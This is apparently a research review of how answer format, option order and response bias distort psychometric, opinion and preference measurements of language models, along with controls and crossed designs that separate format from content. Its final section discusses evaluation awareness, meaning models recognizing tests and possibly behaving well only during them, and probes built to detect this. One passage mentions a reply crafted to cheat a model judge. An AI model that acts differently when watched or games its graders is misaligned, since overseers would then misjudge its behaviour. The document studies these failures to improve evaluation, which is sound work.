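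The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. Bias in the proprietary models is therefore a much smaller problem than the results for the whole group suggest.

Another comparison in the study makes the proprietary models look worse. Across the measures with both kinds of item, the mean absolute bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for people's averaged answers. But averaging cancels biases in opposite directions, so 0.09 is lower than the bias of a typical individual. The comparison with the median person is fairer, although random inconsistency in people's answers somewhat inflates the median person's measured bias.

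The correlation between forward and reverse means was still positive among the proprietary models, though weaker than among the open models. Ten models are too few to estimate it well. A correlation of +0.4 in a sample of that size would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +0.8, and these models are not fully independent because several come from the same developer. Meyer and colleagues therefore treat the proprietary results as descriptive.

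*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, July 2026) tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations on moral dilemmas and found both response bias and stable judgments. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias toward a word, a position, a label or a type of verdict, although all of these biases were small for Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting.

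Huang also asked the models, in many equivalent wordings, to rate each course of action on a numerical scale. On a scale from −1 to +1, a model's position on a dilemma typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between wordings. The models' positions on particular dilemmas were evidently fairly stable, even when their yes/no answers were strongly biased. But a stable position on a dilemma is much narrower than a personality trait.

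Models can also differ in ways that a general bias does not explain. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open models, which judged words on qualities such as how concrete, exciting or moral they are. The study split the variation in ratings into what the models had in common, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular response to each word, and noise. These word-specific responses accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average.

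Some of that 16.9% may come from how the models use the scale. The analysis removes a constant preference for high or low numbers, but not a tendency to use more extreme numbers for every word. Because such a tendency would raise some ratings and lower others, it would look like a response to particular words. The differences do not seem to be just noise, though, because a model's deviations on one quality were easier to predict from its own deviations on other qualities than from other models' deviations.

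Meyer and colleagues leave open the possibility that models have dispositions. They point out that a statement such as "I like to go to parties" assumes a body and a social life, so the questionnaires may be unsuitable even if models have stable tendencies.

### Studies that report valid personality scores

The best-known evidence for valid measurement comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models the same 300-item inventory under 1,250 combinations of short personal descriptions, instructions and answer scales. Reliability was in the mid to high 0.90s for a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM trained to follow instructions. For GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, scores on this inventory correlated at 0.90 on average with scores on a different Big Five questionnaire.

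Response bias alone cannot explain these results, because 40% to 60% of the items on each scale are reverse-keyed. On a 60-item scale with 40% of the items reversed, pure bias can't raise alpha above about 0.6. The better models must have given opposite answers to opposite statements.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different kinds of variation, and a model can describe a given character consistently without having a distinctive character of its own. Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model's answers across many prompts, which varied the personal description and the wording together, while Meyer and colleagues compared different models without any assigned character.

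*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for consistent answers. Many items make it obvious which trait they measure, so a model can recognize related items and give matching, socially desirable answers. When the researchers rewrote items to make the trait less obvious, eight open models answered less consistently. Reverse-keyed items cannot detect this problem, because a model that recognizes the trait can also recognize which answer is desirable.

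Song and colleagues tested whether the questionnaire scores matched other behavior by measuring the probability the models assigned to different replies to everyday requests. Earlier research had linked each reply to particular traits. The ranking of a model's five traits was similar on two personality questionnaires, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The average correlation between the questionnaire rankings and those from the everyday replies was only 0.26 for one questionnaire and 0.11 for the other.

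### Whether the answers predict behavior

The mismatch might arise because the traits were designed for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. He gave them to 25 models and found five groups of related items, each with an alpha of at least 0.93.

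Reverse-keying about half of the directly worded items does not protect the alphas from response bias, because Contreras set each item's scoring direction by its statistical relationship with the rest of its group, not by its intended key. If bias makes a forward and a reverse item move together, the procedure treats them as measuring the same thing.

More importantly, the models' descriptions of themselves had little correlation with how human raters judged their replies to ordinary requests on the same five qualities. The average correlation was 0.09. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, and was −0.14 for guardedness, the quality on which the human ratings were most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

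*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found that models with worse scores on established tests of sexism and racism tended to show less bias in two practical tasks. The study tested 17 models and compared their scores with gender stereotypes in reference letters they wrote and with differences in the neighborhoods they recommended to Black and white users.

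More specific questions can predict behavior better, at least within one conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward a task before the models did it. For example, they asked whether the models intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. On tasks involving risk, honesty and giving in to social pressure, the average correlation between answers and behavior was +0.40, similar to results in people. Big Five scores barely predicted behavior on the same tasks.

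The correlation differed widely between models. Across all the tasks, it was +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what its answers implied. The models could also see their earlier answers while doing the task, so some of the agreement may have come from staying consistent within the conversation. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the relationship largely disappeared for social pressure but remained for honesty. Users will not normally begin by giving a model a questionnaire, so an evaluator who uses one to predict a deployed model's behavior should test the prediction in a separate conversation.

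## Opinion surveys and pairwise choices

Researchers also attribute opinions and values to language models based on forced choices, where the model must pick one of the options in the prompt. The options may come from an opinion poll or be two outcomes to compare. Here too, evaluators can mistake a response bias, such as a tendency to pick a certain letter or position, for an opinion.

### Census questions

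Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as sex, education and health insurance. They used the standard method at the time, which was to label the answer options with letters and treat the model's probabilities for those letters as its distribution of answers, comparable to the percentages in a poll.

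The study measured how evenly answers were spread using normalized entropy, which is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when only one option is ever chosen. Among people, entropy varies greatly from question to question. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each model's entropy was similar across questions, and larger models tended to have higher entropy.

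The researchers then shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. All the models showed a substantial bias toward A, and many of the smaller ones almost always chose it. The bias remained when A was no longer the first option, so the letter mattered as well as the position.

Averaged over the shuffled orders, the answers of models without instruction training were split almost perfectly evenly among the options on every question. The answers of instruction-trained models varied more but were not consistently closer to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest, was nearer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

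Averaging over both answer orders removes the bias, but it can hide an opinion. Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time regardless of the question, and the other 20% of the time picks its preferred answer with 90% probability. Averaged over both orders, the preferred answer gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%, and the normalized entropy is 0.98, where 1 is an even split. The even answers therefore show that labels and positions dominated under this method, but they do not prove that the models had no other tendencies.

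The results also explain some earlier findings about which groups' opinions models' answers resemble. If one group splits 50–50 on a question and another splits 90–10, a model with nearly even answers will seem to agree with the first group, whatever the question is about. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that untuned models were closest to lower-income people, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, and that they represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the groups closest to the models gave the most even answers in their demographic categories, while the poorly represented groups gave the least even. The same pattern appeared in two large collections of opinion questions, so the models' apparent political and social leanings were probably an artifact of their nearly even answers.

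### Response biases known from people

People's answers also depend on how a question is asked. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models react to the same changes as people do. They built 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew Research Center polls. Some pairs contained one of five changes known to shift people's answers: inviting agreement, replacing "not allow" with "forbid" or the reverse, reversing the options, adding "don't know", and removing the middle option. The other pairs contained typos or scrambled letters, which people can read without changing their answers.

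For example, one original question asks whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The changed version, which begins "Wouldn't you agree", asks whether it is more united and offers "Yes" and "No". The answer meaning "more united" is option A in both versions, so a constant preference for A would largely cancel out when the two are compared.

A model with human-like biases would shift in the same direction as people on the first kind of pair and would not shift on the second. None of the nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, matched people on all five biases, and typos or scrambled letters significantly changed every model's answers. Llama 2 70B came closest, but these harmless changes still affected its answers on three of the five biases.

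Training on human ratings of replies made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to changes that affect people's answers and more sensitive to changes that don't, such as typos. In 29 cases, a change that doesn't affect people had a significant effect on the models both before and after this training, and the effect was larger afterward in 23 of them. People are also easier to sway when they are unsure, but the models showed no such pattern. If a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's, that is therefore weak evidence of a human-like bias unless typos leave its answers unchanged.

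Evidence on newer models is narrower. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) cites work by Rupprecht and colleagues in which reversing the options or altering the scale still changed models' answers, sometimes shifting them toward the last option. People filling in written surveys, by contrast, tend to favor the first option.

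### Answer scales and measured bias

Merzlyakova and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters the same gender-related questions in multiple-choice, agreement-scale and free-text form. In one item from the bias test BBQ, a girl finds her math class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing. When asked who is bad at math, Gemma chose "Undetermined" in the multiple-choice form but wrote "The boy" in free text. On the agreement scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy is bad at math.

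Overall, Mistral was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. This is partly because models more often decline to name anyone when they write freely, and the scoring counts this as unbiased. On agreement scales, strong stereotyped answers and strong opposite answers can cancel out in the average. A model that answers half the items with 1 and half with 5 has the same average as one that always answers 3, although only the second is neutral.

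The format also changed which model seemed closest to public opinion. Mistral was closest to the human answers in multiple choice and furthest from them on the agreement scales, while Gemma showed the reverse. But the way the scales are scored makes a model's answers look more like those of a divided public. The model rates each option separately, and the scorer divides each option's average rating by the sum of the averages. Ratings of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 become shares of about 38%, 25%, 21% and 17%, even if the model would choose the first option every time. As in the census study, a flatter distribution can look more human even if the model's opinions match people's no better.

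### Five ways to ask about the same decision

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten recent models on whether an AI agent should carry out a proposed action. The model could choose to act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. The study presented 48 of the scenarios in five formats: the original menu, the same options in a balanced order, a concise version, a version worded like a policy, and an open question without options. For each model, the table gives the largest change from the original format in how often it chose to act, and how often it gave the same answer all five times in the main test.

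| Model | Largest change, percentage points | Scenarios with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3 | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.1 | 91.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17.5 | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0 | 84.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.5 | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.5 | 66.0% |

Each format produced 240 answers per model. Even if every answer were a coin toss, the difference between two formats would have a standard deviation of only 4.6 points, so chance cannot explain the larger changes.

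It is less certain that the formats were equivalent. The policy wording caused the largest change for eight of the ten models, so it may have implied a different standard for acting. Balancing the order of the options is a purer change of format, and it brought every model's answers closer to those of three human annotators, though only barely for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The sensitivity may depend on how ambiguous the decision is. Three of the models chose correctly at least 97% of the time when a written rule determined the answer. Neither GPT-OSS model was among them, so the results do not show whether clear rules would make the least stable models more consistent.

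Pochampally also gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask the user less often than they had chosen to ask permission when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unknown because the tasks also required a different form of reply and did not show the proposed action or mention permission. Even so, each model was more likely to take an action as an agent if it had approved of that action as a judge.

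### Earlier answers in the same conversation

The order of the questions in a survey can also affect its results. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 open models of up to about 73 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong filled in the first answer as "Yes" or "No", so that the two versions differed in exactly one token, and recorded how the model answered the second question.

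The measure is the change in log-odds:

κ = log-odds(second "Yes" | first "Yes") − log-odds(second "Yes" | first "No")

If the model answers "Yes" to the second question 60% of the time after a "Yes" to the first and 40% of the time after a "No", κ is about 0.81. A negative κ means that a "Yes" to the first question makes a "Yes" to the second less likely.

Removing a single component of each model's internal state left at most 17% of the effect in any model. The same component was involved across topics, whether the questions were about food or politicians, so the effect seems to be a general influence of having said "Yes" or "No", adjusted for how the questions relate.

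Some of this influence is reasonable. The main prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult, and the first answer is a clue to what that adult is like. But an evaluator who asks a whole questionnaire in one conversation may mistake the influence of the first few answers for a coherent set of opinions. Asking each question in a new conversation, as Meyer and colleagues did with their personality items, avoids this.

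### From choices to a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in the choices 23 models made between two outcomes. They drew each pair from a list of 500 outcomes, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked the models which they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B".

The researchers then assigned each outcome x a *utility*, a number for how much the model values it. The utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so the probability of choosing x over y is

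P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible, and the means then give the ranking.

No ranking fits well if the choices often form cycles, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models, and concluded that language models develop coherent values as they get larger.

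Presentation order alone could have produced such a result. If the outcome nearer the top of the list always appeared as option A, a model that always replied "A" would reproduce the order of the list, with no circles. The researchers prevented this by presenting each pair in both orders and pooling the answers. A model that always replies "A" then chooses each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent, as a model choosing at random would.

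Pooling can also make a real preference look weak. *DIAL* (2026) uses a model of pairwise choices with a separate term b for position. If sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two options and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then

P(i chosen when shown first) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + b)

P(i chosen when shown second) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ − b)

With a score difference of 1 and a position term of 3, the model chooses i 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The pooled figure is 55%, but without the position habit it would be σ(1), or 73%. If the habit is equally strong for every pair, pooling still shows which option the model prefers but understates how strongly. Recording the two orders separately lets researchers estimate both the preference and the habit.

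Always picking the first option may reflect indifference for some pairs, as defenders of pooling argue, because a model with no preference still has to answer. The pooled 50% cannot confirm this, but allowing ties is one way to check. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to choose, they picked the same position both times in 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge. Adding an "Equal" option let the researchers separate consistent ties from choices that changed with the order.

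The effect of position on models' choices varies widely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs of a test of whether models prefer model-written text. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed under 9% of one model's choices in two political science studies, and the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.98.

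### Choices that one ranking predicts

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings in the same way for seven newer models in each of four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The 28 rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and the lowest accuracy for any ranking was 88.9%.

If the order of the options is balanced, a position habit cannot explain a ranking's high accuracy in predicting choices, because the ranking would predict the choices of a model that followed only position about half the time. The rankings reflect something in the options themselves. But every choice used the same kind of question, so high accuracy does not show that the ranking would hold for a different one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used four wordings and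 both option orders on four sets of items, and found that several rankings predicted the choices better than one.

A ranking can also predict most choices and still miss contradictions between similar options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 statements, mostly from the list by Mazeika and colleagues, and wrote six variants of each to form a "ladder" of seven steps from least to most desirable. Models compared each step with 30 other statements, ten times in each order. A more desirable step should win at least as often as a less desirable one. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this condition, even though a step's position on the ladder helped to predict held-out choices.

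This test also has a format problem, because a sequence with flat win rates passes. A model that always replied "A" would produce a 50% win rate at every step and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its win rates were notably flat, and only 58% of its sequences showed a significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points but also made significant trends less common. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from the models responding less to the differences between steps.

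### Rankings that do not motivate

To test whether outcomes the models ranked highly act as incentives, Zhou and Ackerman asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. One version of the prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome near the top of the model's own ranking, and the other version named an outcome near the bottom. Three model judges compared the two pieces in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes. They also tested other changes to the prompt.

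| First prompt, compared with second | Share of comparisons the first won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, compared with low-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for effort, compared with none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Position bias in the judges could push a real difference toward 50%, but the same procedure easily detected the effect of the appeal for effort. That result also shows that the models had room to improve, and the result for harmful outcomes shows that they did not ignore what the sponsor would fund. A format artifact is therefore an unlikely explanation for the missing effect.

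The more likely error is calling the ranking a set of goals. A model can answer one type of question very consistently even if its answers don't affect how hard it works. But the experiment covers only writing quality, and Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their donation advice and refusals.

### Numbers that do not add up

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for amounts of money instead of choices. They gave six models a description of what a user wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, then asked two types of question. One asked for the highest price the user would pay for an item. The other gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive to the user.

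Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for room X and $240 for room Y, and the listed prices are $200 and $180. Room X is then worth $100 more than its price and room Y $60 more, so Y's price would have to fall by $40 to make it as good a deal as X. If the model is asked directly how large that cut must be and its answer is $15, no single set of values can reproduce all three answers.

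The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the replies, so random variation is unlikely to explain large gaps. Each model's averages were inconsistent with any single set of values. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two types of question differed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of the comparisons, but they clearly favored opposite offers in only 2% to 13%.

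These results are compatible with the 94% accuracy, because a ranking requires only the direction of each preference and gives little information about its size. The results also concern the preferences of a described user, so they are not direct evidence of the models' own values.

A format effect explains this finding better than the other two, since the amounts changed with the form of the question while the user and the items stayed the same. The test assumes that money is worth the same to the user at every price, which is wrong for someone on a tight budget. But a tight budget should matter most for apartments, which cost well over $1,000 a month, and the errors there were among the smallest relative to price. People's stated prices also depend on how the question is asked, and Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the study cannot show whether the models are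 less consistent than the users they stand in for.

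## Controls and crossed designs that separate format from content

Evaluators can't know in advance what a survey of a model's values should find, but they can test the measurement pipeline on inputs whose correct results they know. A *negative control* contains nothing for the test to detect, so it should score at zero or chance. A *positive control* is a known success, so it should get full marks. If either control gets the wrong score, the pipeline has a fault, regardless of the model's ability.

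### Answering without the question

A common negative control for multiple-choice tests shows the model the answer options without the question. If answering correctly requires the question, accuracy should fall to about 25% with four options.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate-court judges. The model saw each set of options in eight random orders and picked the right one 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 11.8% of the questions, which chance alone would produce for fewer than one question in the whole set. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently, and its options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Only the first phrase appears in the Civil Code, so a model that knows the code can choose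 between them without seeing the question.

Ovcharov then dropped the questions that Haiku got right in at least five of the eight orders. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, but some other models still did well without the question.

| Model | Score from the options alone | Expected from letter preference | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
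| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

The middle column is the score a model would get from its preference for certain letters. If it picks letter j in a share q_j of its answers, and j is correct for a share g_j of the questions, the expected score is

Σ q_j g_j

Llama chose A 92% of the time, and A is correct for 29% of the questions, so its preference for A explains almost its whole score. Comparing that score with the 25% expected from random guessing would make it seem that Llama was getting information from the options.

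An evaluator can shuffle the answer key among the questions and mark the stored replies again, without any new model runs. By the same formula, a sound scorer should then return about Σ q_j g_j, while a model judge that accepts everything would return 100%.

Another way to remove letter preference is to place the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If the model ignores what the options say, its accuracy in each position is how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies add up to 100%. On a sample of 400 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the correct option first and 65.0% with it last, which is a strong position bias. Its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it was also using the content, while GPT-5.6's added up to 201%.

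Testing models on the options without the question should also give a chance result when the options contain no information. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the four-choice options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% without the question, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. A preference for certain answer letters could explain the difference.

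A score far below chance is also a failure. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in some of the Ukrainian questions with correct answers to other questions, and Sonnet's score when it saw only the options fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. The options still gave information about the answer, but that information now led Sonnet to choose wrong options.

High scores without the question also occur outside law. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports a score of 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, without the image or the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science test, from the options alone.

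They also read samples of the models' written reasoning and found that the models often tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where the model chose the right option and 9% of those where it chose a wrong one. The models may have seen some questions in training, and written reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer. Still, working out the question and then answering it takes some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

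*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives models the answer options without the question, and counts a question as having a shortcut only if models choose the right option but guess the wrong question. In one example, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or by inferring that the question is about recycling. Only the first is a shortcut. A high score without the question is therefore a reason to inspect the test, but not proof that the model lacks the knowledge.

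*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) points out that shuffling the options stops a model from gaining by always choosing one letter, but not by always choosing one label, such as "true". In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), a baseline that ignores the question and picks the option most often correct in the training data scores 28.1%, while chance is 25.0%. The paper also describes a control that pairs each question with another question's options, which should reduce a model that relies on the question to chance.

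### Replies with a known mark

An agent that does nothing should fail nearly every task. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer accepted empty responses to these because nothing had changed.

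Tasks with impossible requests are worth keeping because refusing such requests is a useful skill. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks, requires a decision and a reason code, so an agent can't pass by declining without reading the order. Agents that read nothing solved at most 2 of its 50 payment tasks. Its developers also wrote positive controls, which are agents that should score 100%. But on one public set of tax tasks, an agent that deliberately made two mistakes still scored 80%, which the do-nothing controls would not have revealed.

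In *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent benchmark, a do-nothing agent passed none of 397 tasks. *CogArena* (2026), which gives models behavioral experiments, tested its measures with a script that presses random keys. The script passed some measures too easily, so the developers tightened, replaced or dropped four.

Giving the same reply to every prompt can also test a model judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that one such reply, which ignored the instructions, had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The reply was meant to cheat, so the result shows that the judge could be fooled but does not show that it misjudged ordinary replies.

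A constant answer also gives a baseline for the judge's own accuracy. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues tested judges that look for writing errors in exam questions. On one set, always answering "no error" was 93% accurate, compared with 87% for GPT-5, although Cohen's kappa was 0 for the constant answer and 0.30 for GPT-5.

The cheapest control of all is a handful of replies that the evaluator writes by hand. For the question about which gas makes up most of the atmosphere, where B is nitrogen, they might include these:

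| Hand-written reply | Mark it should get |
|---|---|
| B | Right |
| The answer is (B). | Right |
| Nitrogen is a gas that makes up most of the air. | Right, unless the test is about following the format |
| It is not B. | Wrong |
| A, B, C or D | Wrong |
| (empty) | Whatever the published rule for missing answers says |

The simple extractor that mistakes the article "a" for option A would fail on the third reply and on the fourth, where the only letter standing alone is B. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking for negation and for replies that list every possible answer.

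### Crossing personas with prompt wording

Controls can reveal a fault, but they usually don't show how much of a result comes from the format. A *crossed design* can measure that share by varying format and content independently and testing every combination. Adding reverse-keyed items to a questionnaire is a small example, because each trait is then tested with statements worded in both directions.

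In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) applied a larger design to personality tests in which a model plays a described person. They used five personas and wrote five versions of each of four other parts of the prompt: the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the item, and the symbols for the answer options, such as 1–5 or A–E. Combining these in every way gives 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts for each item. They ran these prompts on 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a test of "dark" traits such as narcissism.

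For each prompt, they recorded the probability the model gave each point on the five-point answer scale. They compared these distributions using the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. If the model puts all its probability on 3 under one prompt and on 4 under another, the distance is 1. If only half the probability moves from 3 to 4, the distance is 0.5.

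With the persona and item fixed, answers to two supposedly equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps on the Big Five questionnaire, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols moved the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols.

To compare these effects with the effect of the persona, the researchers calculated how much of the variation each part explains. If answers are much closer together among prompts that share an instruction than among all the prompts, the instruction explains a large share. Let R² be the share that a part explains, and let W be the sum of R² for the four parts that should not matter. The *artifact share of explained variation* is then

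W / (W + R²(persona))

Suppose the persona explains 20% of the variation, the instruction 15%, the symbols 10%, and the two kinds of rewording 5% together. The instruction, symbols, and rewording then account for 30 of the 50 percentage points explained, so the artifact share is 60%. The measured artifact share was above 50% for most models and most items, and for some items it was above 50% even in the 14-billion-parameter models.

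The formula for the artifact share counts four parts against one, so the share would be 80% if all five had equal influence. This makes 50% a less natural dividing line than it looks. The result also depends on how much the personas differ. One is a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and coding, and it is hard to tell from this whether she is talkative. More sharply different personas would probably have explained more of the variation. The artifact share is therefore specific to the combination of model, questionnaire and personas, and may differ in another study.

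I doubt that the instructions are equivalent, though Schwager and colleagues regard them as equivalent almost by definition. One tells the model to respond "in a way that matches your description", which directs it to the persona, while another introduces a psychological evaluation and never mentions the description. Some of the difference in the model's answers may be a reasonable response to different requests. The option symbols are a cleaner test, since "4" and "D" both stand for "agree".

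The persona wordings are even less equivalent. The original describes someone who sometimes puts off financial reviews, and one rewrite adds financial struggles and "economic pressure". Yet rewording the persona had one of the smallest effects, so many of the models may have made little use of it. The researchers similarly say that some changes hardly affected Llama-3.2-1B's answers because it failed to process those parts of the prompt.

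Likelihood scoring could also have contributed. On average, Ministral's two larger models gave over 30% of their probability to tokens that were not answer options, and the scorer rescaled the rest. But Qwen3-8B gave only 0.1% to such tokens, and its answers still moved by 0.63 steps, so this does not explain the main result. Roman numerals could also distort the scores. If the software splits "III" into several tokens, the first may be the same "I" that stands for the lowest point on the scale, which would then get too much probability.

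### Format and context inside a model

Research on a model's internal workings can also confuse format with content. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Some researchers use probes to look for *evaluation awareness*, which is when a model recognizes that someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness could make tests misleading, because a model might behave well only during them.

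Probes for evaluation awareness are usually trained on benchmark questions, labeled as tests, and ordinary chat requests, labeled as deployment (real use). But the two groups also differ in layout, so a probe could separate them by layout alone. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) crossed format with context, using Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rewrote real chat requests as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue test served as conversational test prompts. The table gives the share of each group that the probe classified as tests.

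| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests in their original form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe's output matched the format almost perfectly and did not depend on the context. Rewriting the chat requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. When the training data paired each context with both formats, the error on reformatted chat requests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%.

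The second probe may not detect awareness of a test either. Its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it could have learned, for example, to recognize the dialogue dataset. The label for the last row is also debatable. A multiple-choice question with four lettered options is good evidence of a test, even if the topic came from a real user.

In June 2026, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues followed this up in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asking up to 37 open models whether a conversation came from a test. On ordinary transcripts, the best model had an AUC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, the best AUC was 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognize tests was therefore a response to the format.

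Probes seemed to do better. Nayan and colleagues trained them on the original wording of another set of prompts and tested them on rewrites. The probes' AUC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. The researchers concluded that the models contain a real signal about evaluation that does not depend on format.

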